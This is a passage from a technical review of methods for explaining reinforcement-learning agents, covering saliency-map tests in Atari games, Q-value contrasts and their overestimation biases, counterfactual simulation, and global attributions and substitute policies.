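In Breakout, an agent that digs a tunnel through the bricks can send the ball above the wall, where it bounces around and scores quickly. If the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The highlighting on the tunnel grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. The highlighting also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

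Their next experiment used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the agent travels along passages and avoids enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. The researchers changed only the number on the screen, in four ways:

- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number at the same intervals;
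- they fixed it for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Over the first 1,000 steps, these changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early. But the highlighting on the score varied over time almost as it did in normal play. Changes in highlighting therefore predicted changes in reward poorly, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.29 across the three kinds of map.

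The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, based on maps where enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, the object maps showed at most a weak relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, and the direction of that relation varied from enemy to enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. The blur maps showed a weak tendency for closer enemies to be brighter in normal play, but this largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies.

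These results are much stronger evidence against the stories than against the maps. In the score experiment, the maps correctly highlighted the score, since changing it harmed the agent, but they couldn't show which changes would do the most harm. In the other two experiments, Atrey and colleagues measured changes in the highlighting but not in the agent's behavior. If an agent had learned about tunnels on only one side of the screen, it would depend less on a tunnel on the other side, and an accurate map should then fade as theirs did. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general would still be false.

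The paper concludes that saliency maps are exploratory, not explanatory. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but other evidence has to confirm it. The study covers only two games and one training method, so it can't show how often maps mislead people. But its conclusion requires only that the same map can fit several different accounts of the agent, and in Amidar similar highlighting accompanied very different results.

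### A cue with a known answer

Maps have worked well in at least one case where the researchers knew in advance what the agents relied on. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the frames in three Atari games. The pattern of bright and dark pixels encoded a strong expert agent's most likely action. New agents then learned to imitate the expert from these frames. A control group learned the same way from frames with random hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

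After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that had received real hints. The control group makes this result convincing because both groups saw extra pixels at the top of the screen, so the maps must have reflected what each network had learned and not just which pixels were eye-catching.

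A test with one planted cue can show that a map can expose a shortcut, but not that it would expose most shortcuts. The cue in this test was small, separate from the game, and enough by itself to determine the action. A natural shortcut may involve several objects, or an object that a good player would watch anyway. The agents in this test also learned by imitation, not from reward.

The experiment doesn't give a false alarm rate either. The researchers compared the maps by eye, and in some frames the maps for agents with real hints also highlighted the ball. We can't tell whether those agents needed the ball without changing the ball and the hints separately. Nobody had to work out why the hint mattered, because everyone knew what it was for. In Amidar, by contrast, the researchers could see that the score mattered but had to guess why.

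### Randomized weights and uncovered pixels

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* replaces judgement by eye with two automatic tests. It covers DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 states from each game. Two of its five methods, the blur method and SARFA, were designed for agents. The other three come from image classification:

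- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.
- RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.
- LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of removing them.

The randomization test checks whether a map of what a network has learned changes, as it should, when that learning is destroyed. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and adding one layer at a time. After each step they drew a new map and compared it with the original. Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, even though that layer turns the network's internal signals into the values of particular actions.

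To find the cause, the researchers modified the blur method in two ways. Covering patches with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of summing the squared changes for all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. A plausible reason is that a patch that strongly affects the layer below will change some of the outputs whatever the output weights are. The original formula counts all of these changes, including those in the values of other actions.

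Passing this test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A program that drew a random picture every time would pass, because its maps would never resemble the originals.

The insertion test checks whether the highlighted pixels can restore the agent's output. It starts with an image that is all black or all random noise, then uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, in the map's order of importance. A good map should restore the output quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The researchers measured both the Q-value and the advantage of the agent's original choice. For comparison, they also uncovered pixels in the order given by random maps.

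The results depended heavily on the background. The table shows average areas for the Ms. Pac-Man agent, where higher is better. Areas for the Q-value are not comparable with those for the advantage.

| Output to restore | Source of the map | Black background | Noise background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Q-value | Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
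| Q-value | Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | SARFA with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Advantage | SARFA with blurred patches | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Advantage | Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches did about six times as well as a random map on the black background, but worse than random on the noise background. With grey patches, the order reversed. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison at restoring the advantage from noise, but two methods later beat the random maps with a different type of patch.

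These failures are more serious because the researchers had tuned the methods on the insertion test. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, among those that took no more than three seconds per map, chose the ones that scored best. No method did well on every version of the test.

The benchmark also supports the distinction between a value and a preference. SARFA did best at restoring the advantage from a black image, except in Breakout, while other methods did better on the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined marked the displayed score as relevant, although the other methods' maps regularly did. That makes sense if the score affects every action's value about equally.

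### Pictures the network has never seen

The effect of the background points to a general cause of failure. A mostly black frame or a blurred ball never occurs in the game, so the network's outputs for it may be arbitrary. If blurring the ball changes the agent's action, the agent may have lost track of the ball, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar blur. The insertion test has the same weakness, so a low score can mean that the map is wrong or only that the network behaves oddly on half-covered images.

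Atrey and colleagues call a change that alters the pixels but not the game a distortion. They prefer semantics-preserving interventions, which change the state of the game but keep the concept in question. For example, when they mirrored a Breakout scene, the tunnel remained a tunnel. The game renders the new state, so the resulting image at least follows the game's rules. But a change to the game can easily alter too much, which they call a fat-hand intervention. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy, and any of those distances could account for the agent's new action.

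Filling in missing features only from states the agent has visited also avoids strange images, but it can credit an input that the network ignores, as it did with the radar.

### What a highlighted object means to the agent

Even if every altered picture were realistic, an attribution could still fail for a second reason, because it gives an object a number or a colour, and neither shows what role the object plays in the agent's decision.

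In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) examined a deep agent that scored highly at Pong. The agent's importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it active in the game. The agent could still see the ball but no longer caught it.

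In Pong, the program that controls the opponent makes its paddle constantly follow the ball, so the agent can use that paddle to decide where to put its own. The attribution map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, because it did matter. The agent was probably using the paddle as a substitute for the ball, but a viewer would naturally assume that it was watching its opponent to beat it.

Delfosse and colleagues propose a different kind of agent that makes such roles visible. It first computes named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, then uses a decision tree to choose its action from them. In Pong, an expert could see that the agent depended on the opponent's position, and removing that quantity corrected the fault. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that, on altered Atari games, agents given objects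 instead of raw pixels coped better with changes in appearance but still relied on shortcuts when the rules of the game changed.

### Systems that researchers can check completely

Planted cues let researchers check one dependency at a time. A complex system in which they could check all of them would be better. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built such a system from the Atari 2600, the game console on which researchers first demonstrated deep reinforcement learning. Their two software versions of the console both reproduced the memory and screen of an established emulator exactly on all 64 games they compared. Unlike ordinary emulators, these versions provide gradients, so a researcher can calculate how a joystick movement or a byte of memory affects each pixel.

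The explanation here concerns the console, not an agent playing on it. The one demonstration uses Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick does nothing. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number of columns, so it changes in steps that a gradient can't pass through. Computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of the position instead placed all of it on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from the cannon's movement back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

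The approximation worked here, but that isn't much evidence about attribution in general. The researchers applied it to the cannon's position, so the gradient's appearance on the cannon is unsurprising. Maier and colleagues state that they do not rank attribution methods or study a learned agent, so they give no scores for Shapley values, integrated gradients or blur maps.

For small games, one can check a learned agent directly. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, compute exactly which changes to a state leave the agent's action the same. The user first describes each state by a few factors, such as a taxi's row and column. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one step in one number, or in one category such as the destination. The search then works outwards:

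1. Ask the policy what it does in the starting state and in all of its neighbours.
2. Wherever the action is the same, add that state to the region and check its neighbours too.
3. Wherever the action differs, record the state and do not search beyond it.

The states with the same action form a "robustness region". The closest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The method needs only the policy's actions, so nobody has to choose a blur or a baseline.

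They applied it to DQN agents in a taxi game with 500 states. In one state, the taxi is at the stop where the passenger is waiting, and the fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The region consists of three states that differ only in the destination. (The fourth destination is presumably missing because it is the stop where the passenger already is.) Moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger to another stop changes the action. So for this decision, the agent relies on the positions of the taxi and the passenger and ignores which of the three destinations it has to reach.

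In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. A half-trained agent wrongly went north, and its region contained only that one state. The fully trained agent went south, and its region contained 125 states. A large region is a good sign here, but it would be a bad sign for the pickup, which is correct in very few states.

The researchers also studied an agent that had to reach a goal in a six-by-six grid. In one state, its decision to move forward held across 16 states. In another, the decision held across only two, so a small change in position or direction was enough to make the agent turn, a weakness that the total reward would not have revealed.

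Such a search is feasible only because these games are small. A DQN's input has 28,224 pixel values. Changing one by a single shade gives up to 56,448 neighbouring images, and changing two gives about 1.6 billion. Elashkin and Grumberg's faster version stops at the nearest states where the agent chooses a different action, but it must still examine every image up to that distance. The results also depend on which factors the user chooses, and raw pixels would be poor factors.

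Exactness does not solve the problem of unrealistic states either. Only 404 of the taxi game's 500 states can occur, but the search may include any of the 500. The search correctly shows what the policy would do in an impossible state, but that behavior may have little to do with why the policy works in the possible ones.

### Using maps to decide what to test

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this criticism. They propose using maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues also recommend. The best example is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), which states that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the features they highlight.

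Researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. They then divided each network's output among the pixels with a method that passes credit backwards through the layers, and added up the credit for each object over a fixed set of 50 frames. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the credit for DQN and QR-DQN but only about 20% for A2C and PPO. Maps from three other methods were also concentrated on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN.

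This suggested that changing the bricks would harm DQN and QR-DQN most. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, those agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, changing the colour of a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

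A second experiment used a two-ball version of Pong. In one variant, the second ball brought no reward, but the maps still gave it some credit. In trials where agents could play only one ball, they most often chose the one that had received more credit. Agents from the variant with the unrewarded ball still sometimes played that ball. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

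These experiments are good evidence that researchers can use maps to find real dependencies. They don't show that the amount of credit measures how much an agent depends on something, because the bricks received about a fifth of the credit for A2C and PPO, yet recolouring them barely hurt the agents' performance. Recolouring is also a narrow test, since an agent could depend on the bricks' positions but not their colour. Recolouring the ball as well would help, because A2C and PPO should then perform worse if they depend on its appearance.

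To settle whether maps show what agents rely on, researchers would need many agents whose dependencies are already known. They could plant several cues in each game, some that the agent has to use and others that are just as noticeable but useless. They would record each map's predictions, then alter one cue at a time within the rules of the game and check whether the agent's action changes. They could count missed cues and false alarms, and compare the maps with random ones and with a simple guess such as "every moving object matters". In small games, an exact search like Elashkin and Grumberg's could supply the right answers.

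If a method clearly beat those comparisons on agents and games that its designers had not used for tuning, researchers could reasonably read its maps as showing what the agent relies on. If it did no better than the simple guess, its maps would not even be a good way to choose hypotheses. In either case, researchers would need to test the role of a highlighted object separately. In Pong, for example, they could move the opponent's paddle away from the ball's height and see whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent or the ball.

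## Does a difference in predicted value show what would have happened?

An attribution describes what a network responds to. A contrast between two Q-values compares the network's predictions, but readers usually also take it as a claim about the world. If a vehicle goes Left because its network predicts 5 fewer points of crash penalty for Left than for Right, a passenger will probably conclude that going Right would have been more dangerous, even though the vehicle never went Right.

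Defenders of such contrasts can reply that the predictions are what needs explaining. The vehicle went Left because its network gave Left a higher value, and the contrast describes this correctly even if the value is wrong. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish explanations that contrast outcomes from those that contrast objectives, such as speed and safety. A wrong prediction makes a contrast of outcomes wrong, but a contrast of objectives can still be correct, because the vehicle did use more fuel to take a route that its network predicted would be safer.

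Critics answer that most people who ask "why not Right?" want to know whether Right would have been worse. For that question, the contrast is only as reliable as the agent's prediction for the foil, Right, which is the action the agent had the least reason to learn about.

### Actions the agent rarely tries

An agent learns an action's value mainly by taking it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an agent always takes the same action in a given state and so receives rewards only for that action and learns nothing about the alternatives. Random exploration prevents this, but a trained agent has usually tried the actions it values most highly far more often than the others.

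The effect appears even in a grid small enough to solve exactly. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a table of learned values led to an optimal action in 98.5% of states on average over 10 runs. Yet the largest error in any state's value averaged 0.34, compared with a value of 6.38 for the starting state. In the plotted run, the errors were concentrated in rarely visited states off the agent's usual path. A foil often leads to such states, so an agent can choose well in almost every state and still predict the values of the alternatives least accurately.

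Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, tested a deep network's value estimates for actions missing from its recorded experience. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and held back about 5% of its experience for testing. They reset the simulator to each held-back state, let the current policy choose an action, and simulated the true next step. The Q-network's error was larger for these new actions than for the held-back ones, even though the agent used the standard safeguards against bad value estimates.

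The new actions in this test were ones the current policy favoured, whereas a foil is an action it rejects. A foil's predicted value may be more accurate than theirs if earlier versions of the policy often took that action, and less accurate if none did. This accuracy is hard to measure directly. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the true Q-values of complicated tasks are difficult to know, so it checks its estimates on a toy problem with a single decision.

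A network can also fail to distinguish between actions. *Digi-Q* (2025) trains agents to operate devices by clicking on a screen. One version it compared used ready-made networks to represent the images and text, and that version's Q-values hardly depended on the action. Its contrasts would be close to zero for every foil, so a user might wrongly conclude that it didn't matter where the agent clicked.

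### The highest of several noisy estimates

More experience does not quickly remove another error, which comes from the way Q-learning works. The agent uses its own estimates to pick the best next action for each update. An action whose value is too high by chance is more likely to be picked, so the updates aim too high on average. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, work out the size of this bias for *m* equally good actions. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

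(m − 1) / (m + 1)

With six actions, that is 5/7, or about 0.71 points. Later updates pass the excess back to earlier states.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how large the bias can become in roulette. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with $0, and almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimated values for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, they were between $9.58 and $9.64.

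A contrast between betting on red and walking away would therefore show the bet as better by more than $22, when walking away is actually better. A contrast between red and black would be off by a few cents at most, because both bets share the same error. Walking away doesn't have this error, because no action follows it whose value could be too high. Van Hasselt and his co-authors point out in the 2015 paper that preferences don't change if every value is too high by the same amount, but in practice the errors differ between states and actions.

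"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" found that DQN overestimated the values of its actions in all 49 Atari games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. In Pong, the agent played optimally even though its value estimates were slightly too high.

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the best next action and the other to value it, but it can underestimate instead. Double DQN, the deep version from 2015, uses an older copy of the same network as the second set. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method, which trains two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience, overestimated less in 42 of the games.

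They measured the error by comparing each prediction with the return the agent later collected. This is possible only for actions the agent took, so the results don't show how wrong the foils' values were. If a foil's value was too high by the same amount as the chosen action's, the contrast between them was correct. If only the chosen action's value was too high, the contrast exaggerated the preference.

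### One different step, then the usual policy

Even a perfectly accurate Q-value can mislead, because Q(s,b) is the return if the agent takes *b* once and then follows its usual policy. Suppose a vehicle at a junction loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, with no discounting. The upper road takes 10 steps and the lower road takes 6. The vehicle has never learned to follow the lower road, and it turns back if placed one step down that road.

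| From the junction | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the upper road | 10 | −10 |
| Take one step down the lower road, then follow the policy | 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 | −12 |
| Follow the lower road throughout | 6 | −6 |

The Q-values are −10 for the upper road and −12 for the lower, so the contrast favours the upper road by 2 points. Both numbers are correct, but a passenger who asks "why not the lower road?" almost certainly means the whole road, and following it throughout would save 4 points.

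This mistake would not arise with exact optimal Q-values, which assume the best possible actions after the first. The lower road would be worth −6. If the vehicle can turn back after one step up, the upper road would be worth −8, because the best plan from there is to return and take the lower road. The optimal values therefore favour the lower road, but by 2 points instead of 4, because they too fix only the first step. Q-learning is designed to learn these values, but it does so only with enough experience of both roads.

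### Recording what the agent expects

A user who could see the expected future that the −12 summarizes would notice that it includes turning back. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call this future the agent's intended outcome. They argue that it is in general impossible to recover from a trained agent's values, so it must be recorded during training.

The proof uses a game with two moves. The agent first goes up or down, and in either place one action then gives 2 points and the other gives 1. The start has a value of 2, and so do both first moves. Someone who sees only the value of the start can't tell whether the agent expects to go up or down. The theorem extends this to every environment with more than one optimal policy.

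The proof therefore assumes a tie between policies and an explainer who works from a single value. An explainer with all the Q-values and the rules of this game would know that the agent will take the action worth 2 after going up, and so could work out what follows each first move and contrast the two futures.

A different example supports their conclusion better. Suppose an action leads at random to one of two states, each worth 1 point. In training, one agent reached mostly the first state and another reached mostly the second. Both agents can end up with identical Q-values, although they learned their estimates for the action from different outcomes. Simulating their policies now would show how often each state follows the action, but not which state each agent mostly reached in training.

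Yau and colleagues record these futures in a belief map, H(s,a), which holds the expected discounted number of times the agent will later take each action in each state. After every step of Q-learning, the program updates the map in the same way as the Q-value:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state *s*′. Multiplying each entry in the learned map by the reward for that state and action and adding the results gives Q(s,a) exactly. This holds throughout training if the values are in a table, both the map and the Q-values start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action. Under these conditions, the sum and Q(s,a) start equal, and each update changes them in the same way, so they stay equal.

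In the example with two roads, the belief map for the lower road would contain the step down, the step back and the 10 steps of the upper road. Subtracting the upper road's map leaves only the step down and the step back, which lose 1 point each and so account for the whole 2-point preference. They also show that the agent's prediction doesn't include following the lower road.

Yau and colleagues tried the method on three standard problems:

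- **Blackjack:** With cards totalling 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for taking another card (hitting) showed the agent continuing to hit until its total was high enough. The contrast showed that sticking was more likely to lose. With 17 against a 9, the contrast went the other way. A weaker agent, trained on a small fixed set of recorded games, expected to go bust too often and so stuck too early.
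- **Cart-pole:** The researchers divided the positions and speeds into 162 coarse states. In one of these, an agent trained by Q-learning expected a push to the right to risk failure, while an agent trained by a method that averages complete returns expected the same of a push to the left.
- **Taxi:** The contrast between the best action and the second-best showed two different but equally good routes. In another state, the worse action would have left the taxi where it was.

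The two cart-pole explanations don't have to contradict each other. Each assumes that its agent will follow its own policy after the action, so a push to the right may be safe for one agent and dangerous for the other. A person who read either explanation as a fact about cart-pole would be misled.

Belief maps also grow quickly. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so a full set of belief maps has 9 million entries, compared with 3,000 in a table of Q-values. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network to predict the map, and the guarantee no longer holds. Unlike in embedded self-prediction, the agent's Q-values don't depend on this second network, so the predicted map can disagree with them. The researchers describe the taxi contrasts from their deep agent as fuzzier but similar. They suggest predicting human concepts instead of individual states, so that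 a chess program could explain a move by predicting that it will lead to a pinned knight.

### Simulating both actions

Running both actions in a simulator is the most direct way to find out what would have happened. The program copies the state, takes the chosen action in one copy and the foil in the other, then follows the agent's policy in both, and averages each action's returns over many runs.

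Luck can easily hide the difference. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* shows how much it helps to give both copies the same random events. Suppose each return is the sum of a part C, which depends on luck that affects both actions equally, and a part E, which depends on the action. With shared luck, the variance of the difference is

Var(E_a − E_b)

If each copy has its own luck, it is

2Var(C) + Var(E_a − E_b)

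If Var(C) is 100 and Var(E_a − E_b) is 4, the variance of the difference is 4 with shared luck and 204 without it, so a program without shared luck would need 51 times as many runs for the same precision.

Such an average still may not show what would have happened on the occasion the user asks about. A blackjack player may want to know what another card would have brought on average, or in the game just played, given how that game went. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds for the result in a particular game. The values for individual runs should equal the ordinary simulated average when averaged over many observed runs.

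Simulation also can't explain a choice that came from a bad prediction. It would show that the roulette player should walk away, but not why the player keeps betting.

Another remedy is to keep the agent's predictions as the explanation and check them against the simulator. Lin and colleagues did this for the predictions in embedded self-prediction, but the average error can be small even when the error for a particular foil is large. Towers and colleagues' lists of future rewards need the same check.

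*Counterfactual Quotient Models* measures how often learned models rank actions correctly. In each of four simulated physics tasks, the simulator ran every candidate action from each of 4,000 test states, using the same random draws for all actions from a given state. The table compares the paper's model (CQM), which learns differences between actions, with a network that predicts values directly. Regret is the average value lost by taking the model's choice instead of the best action, divided by the standard deviation of the action values.

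| Task | Candidate actions | CQM: best action chosen | Value network: best action chosen | CQM: regret | Value network: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 99.98% | 99.0% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Reacher | 5 | 95.5% | 85.3% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cheetah | 5 | 64.1% | 61.2% | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Walker | 5 | 31.3% | 26.7% | 0.243 | 0.285 |

In Cheetah, CQM chose the wrong action more than a third of the time, but these errors did little harm, presumably because many of the actions were almost equally good. A contrast between two such actions may have the wrong sign without mattering much. In Walker, the errors did more harm, and CQM chose the right action only somewhat more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Lack of experience with the foil can't be the reason for these errors, because CQM learned from runs of every candidate action.

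These figures don't carry over directly to trained agents. After the first action, the remaining actions in each 12-step run were random, and the rewards were arbitrary combinations of the measurements instead of the tasks' usual goals.

Neither remedy would help the passenger at the junction. If the vehicle follows its usual policy after the first step, the simulator also returns −10 and −12, so the agent's prediction passes the check and the 6-step route never appears. To find that route, someone would have to change the later actions too.

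### Agents without Q-values

An actor-critic agent such as A3C estimates state values but has no Q-values to compare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that using state values to compare actions one step ahead requires a model of the environment. With a simulator, we can take each action for one step and calculate r + γV(s′). Suppose γ is 0.9, Left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state with value 9, and Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 6. The results are 7.1 for Left and 5.4 for Right, a difference of 1.7 in favor of Left. However, the critic learned its values from states the policy visited, and the state after a foil may not be one of them.

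Running the episode to the end after each action avoids relying on the critic. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025), a study of robot control, does this in 100 states where the choice of action is most ambiguous. The program executes a candidate action, lets the policy finish the task, and averages the returns over several runs for each action. The candidates are sampled from the policy, but the same procedure would work for a foil that the policy never picks.

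These calculations can show that Left is better than Right, but not that the agent chose Left for that reason. The actor computes its probabilities directly from the input and does not use either number.

### The choice of foil

The foil determines how large a preference appears to be, even if there is none. Take six equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. The agent picks the one with the highest estimate, and the apparent preference then depends on the alternative:

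| Foil | Average apparent preference | True difference |
|---|---|---|
| Second-highest estimate | 0.29 | 0 |
| One of the other five at random | 0.86 | 0 |
| Lowest estimate | 1.43 | 0 |

The contrast with the lowest-ranked action is as meaningless as the others, even though it looks the most decisive. A second network trained on separate experience would help to check these contrasts, because its errors would not be biased towards the chosen action. If it predicts no difference between the two actions, or a difference in the opposite direction, the original contrast is probably noise.

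When actions really differ in value, the lowest-ranked foil is often one the agent has rarely tried, so its predicted value is the least reliable. The agent has usually tried the second-ranked action more often, but that action's value may be nearly tied with the first's. An explanation could include how many times the agent tried the foil in similar states, so that the user can judge how much experience supports the comparison.

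Another problem arises when the agent can easily undo the foil, because the difference in predicted value then measures only the points lost in returning to the usual plan. Suppose the vehicle at the junction could also wait for one step. Waiting would be worth −11, so the upper road's predicted value would be 1 point higher, which is the penalty for the delay. The upper road's value is 2 points higher than the lower road's, which is the penalty for going down and coming back. Comparing the roads themselves requires a foil that specifies what the vehicle does at every later step, which makes the foil a policy instead of a single action.

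## From single decisions to the whole policy

An engineer deciding whether to put a vehicle on the road can't read an explanation of every choice it might make. Researchers have extended both kinds of explanation to cover many states at once. They average attributions over states, and they extend contrasts by comparing the agent's policy with a second one.

### Averaging the credits

Let p(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state *s*, and let φᵢ(s) be the local Shapley value of feature *i* in that state. The simplest global value is the average

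Φᵢ = Σ p(s) φᵢ(s)

where the sum runs over all states. Take the first vehicle, with Q(Left) = 10·fuel + 2·obstacle and a baseline of 0. The obstacle gets a credit of +2 when it is on the right and −2 when it is on the left. If the vehicle meets each case half the time, the average is 0, the same as for an input the network ignores. Averaging the sizes of the credits instead gives 2, but this number no longer shows the direction of the effect.

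With conditional Shapley values, each feature's signed credits always cancel if the target is one fixed output, such as the predicted value or the probability of turning right, so its global credit is exactly 0. This is because v(C) is already an average over visited states. Averaging it again over all of them gives the overall average output, whichever features are in C, so adding a feature to C makes no difference on average. At the two junctions with road signs, the arrow's credits for the value estimate average 0, while its credits for performance average 1.25. Performance credits don't have to cancel, because hiding a feature changes how the agent acts.

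The averages also depend on how often the agent visits each state. Suppose the road is clear 98% of the time and the tank is half full on average. Fuel's average credit for Q(Left) is then 5, and the average size of the obstacle's credit is 0.04. Fuel's average is 125 times larger, although fuel never affects the vehicle's choice and the obstacle causes every swerve. Attributing the preference for Left over Right instead of Q(Left) removes fuel from the ranking, but the obstacle's average is still only 0.08, so a reader can't tell from it that the obstacle occasionally matters a great deal.

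For performance, the global version that Rachum and colleagues describe hides features in every state, while the local version hides them in only one, so a global credit is not just an average of local credits. Suppose a vehicle passes ten junctions, each with an arrow that changes at random between trips, and loses 2 points for each wrong turn. Without the arrow, it guesses, and on average makes one wrong turn before it guesses right. Hiding the arrow at one junction therefore lowers its expected score by 2 points. Hiding the arrows at all ten lowers the expected score by 20 points counted from the first junction onward and by 2 counted from the last, an average of 11 across the junctions. The local credit is more useful for estimating the effect of a momentary sensor failure, and the global credit for a permanent one.

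*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) plots the average size of the credits for agents that play Lunar Lander. Vertical speed had the largest average for agents trained with each of three algorithms. Altitude came second for two of the algorithms and horizontal position for the third. A pilot would expect this ranking, so it is reassuring but not very informative. Two of the inputs indicate whether a leg is touching the ground. Because they change only at the end of a flight, their averages could be small even if they determined when the agent cut its engines.

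### Replacing the policy with a readable one

An engineer could predict what the agent will do from a decision tree or a short equation that imitates the policy, provided that it behaves like the original. A ranking of inputs isn't enough to make that prediction.

SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to build such a substitute for agents with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games with up to 18 actions. Their version has five steps:

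1. Compute the list of Shapley values for each state the agent visited.
2. Sort these lists into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the list that is most nearly the same distance from both centres, and look up the state it came from.
4. Record what the original policy does in that state. The first SILVER inferred the action from the clusters instead.
5. Fit a decision tree or a regression to these states and actions.

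Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the substitute learns from only 36 states out of 1,000 episodes of play. Those states are also a questionable choice, because the clustering step doesn't use the agent's actions and a cluster may not correspond to any one action. A state halfway between two clusters may therefore be far from the point where the agent switches between actions.

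Qian and Zhao measure fidelity as the percentage of states in which the substitute and the original policy choose the same action. Fidelity predicted the substitute's score poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the agent. This can happen because disagreements hardly affect the score in some states but matter a lot in others, such as when a ghost is close.

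ReShap drops the clusters and fits the substitute to every state and action from 1,000 episodes. Qian and colleagues still compute Shapley values, but only to annotate the result. Their substitutes would be identical without the Shapley values, so the substitutes' scores are not evidence for or against the attributions. The table gives each substitute's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

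| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

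The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they took the same action in every state, a policy any substitute can copy. Linear regression did badly because it treats the action's number as a quantity. When actions 2 and 4 are equally likely, it averages them and picks action 3, which may be unrelated to both.

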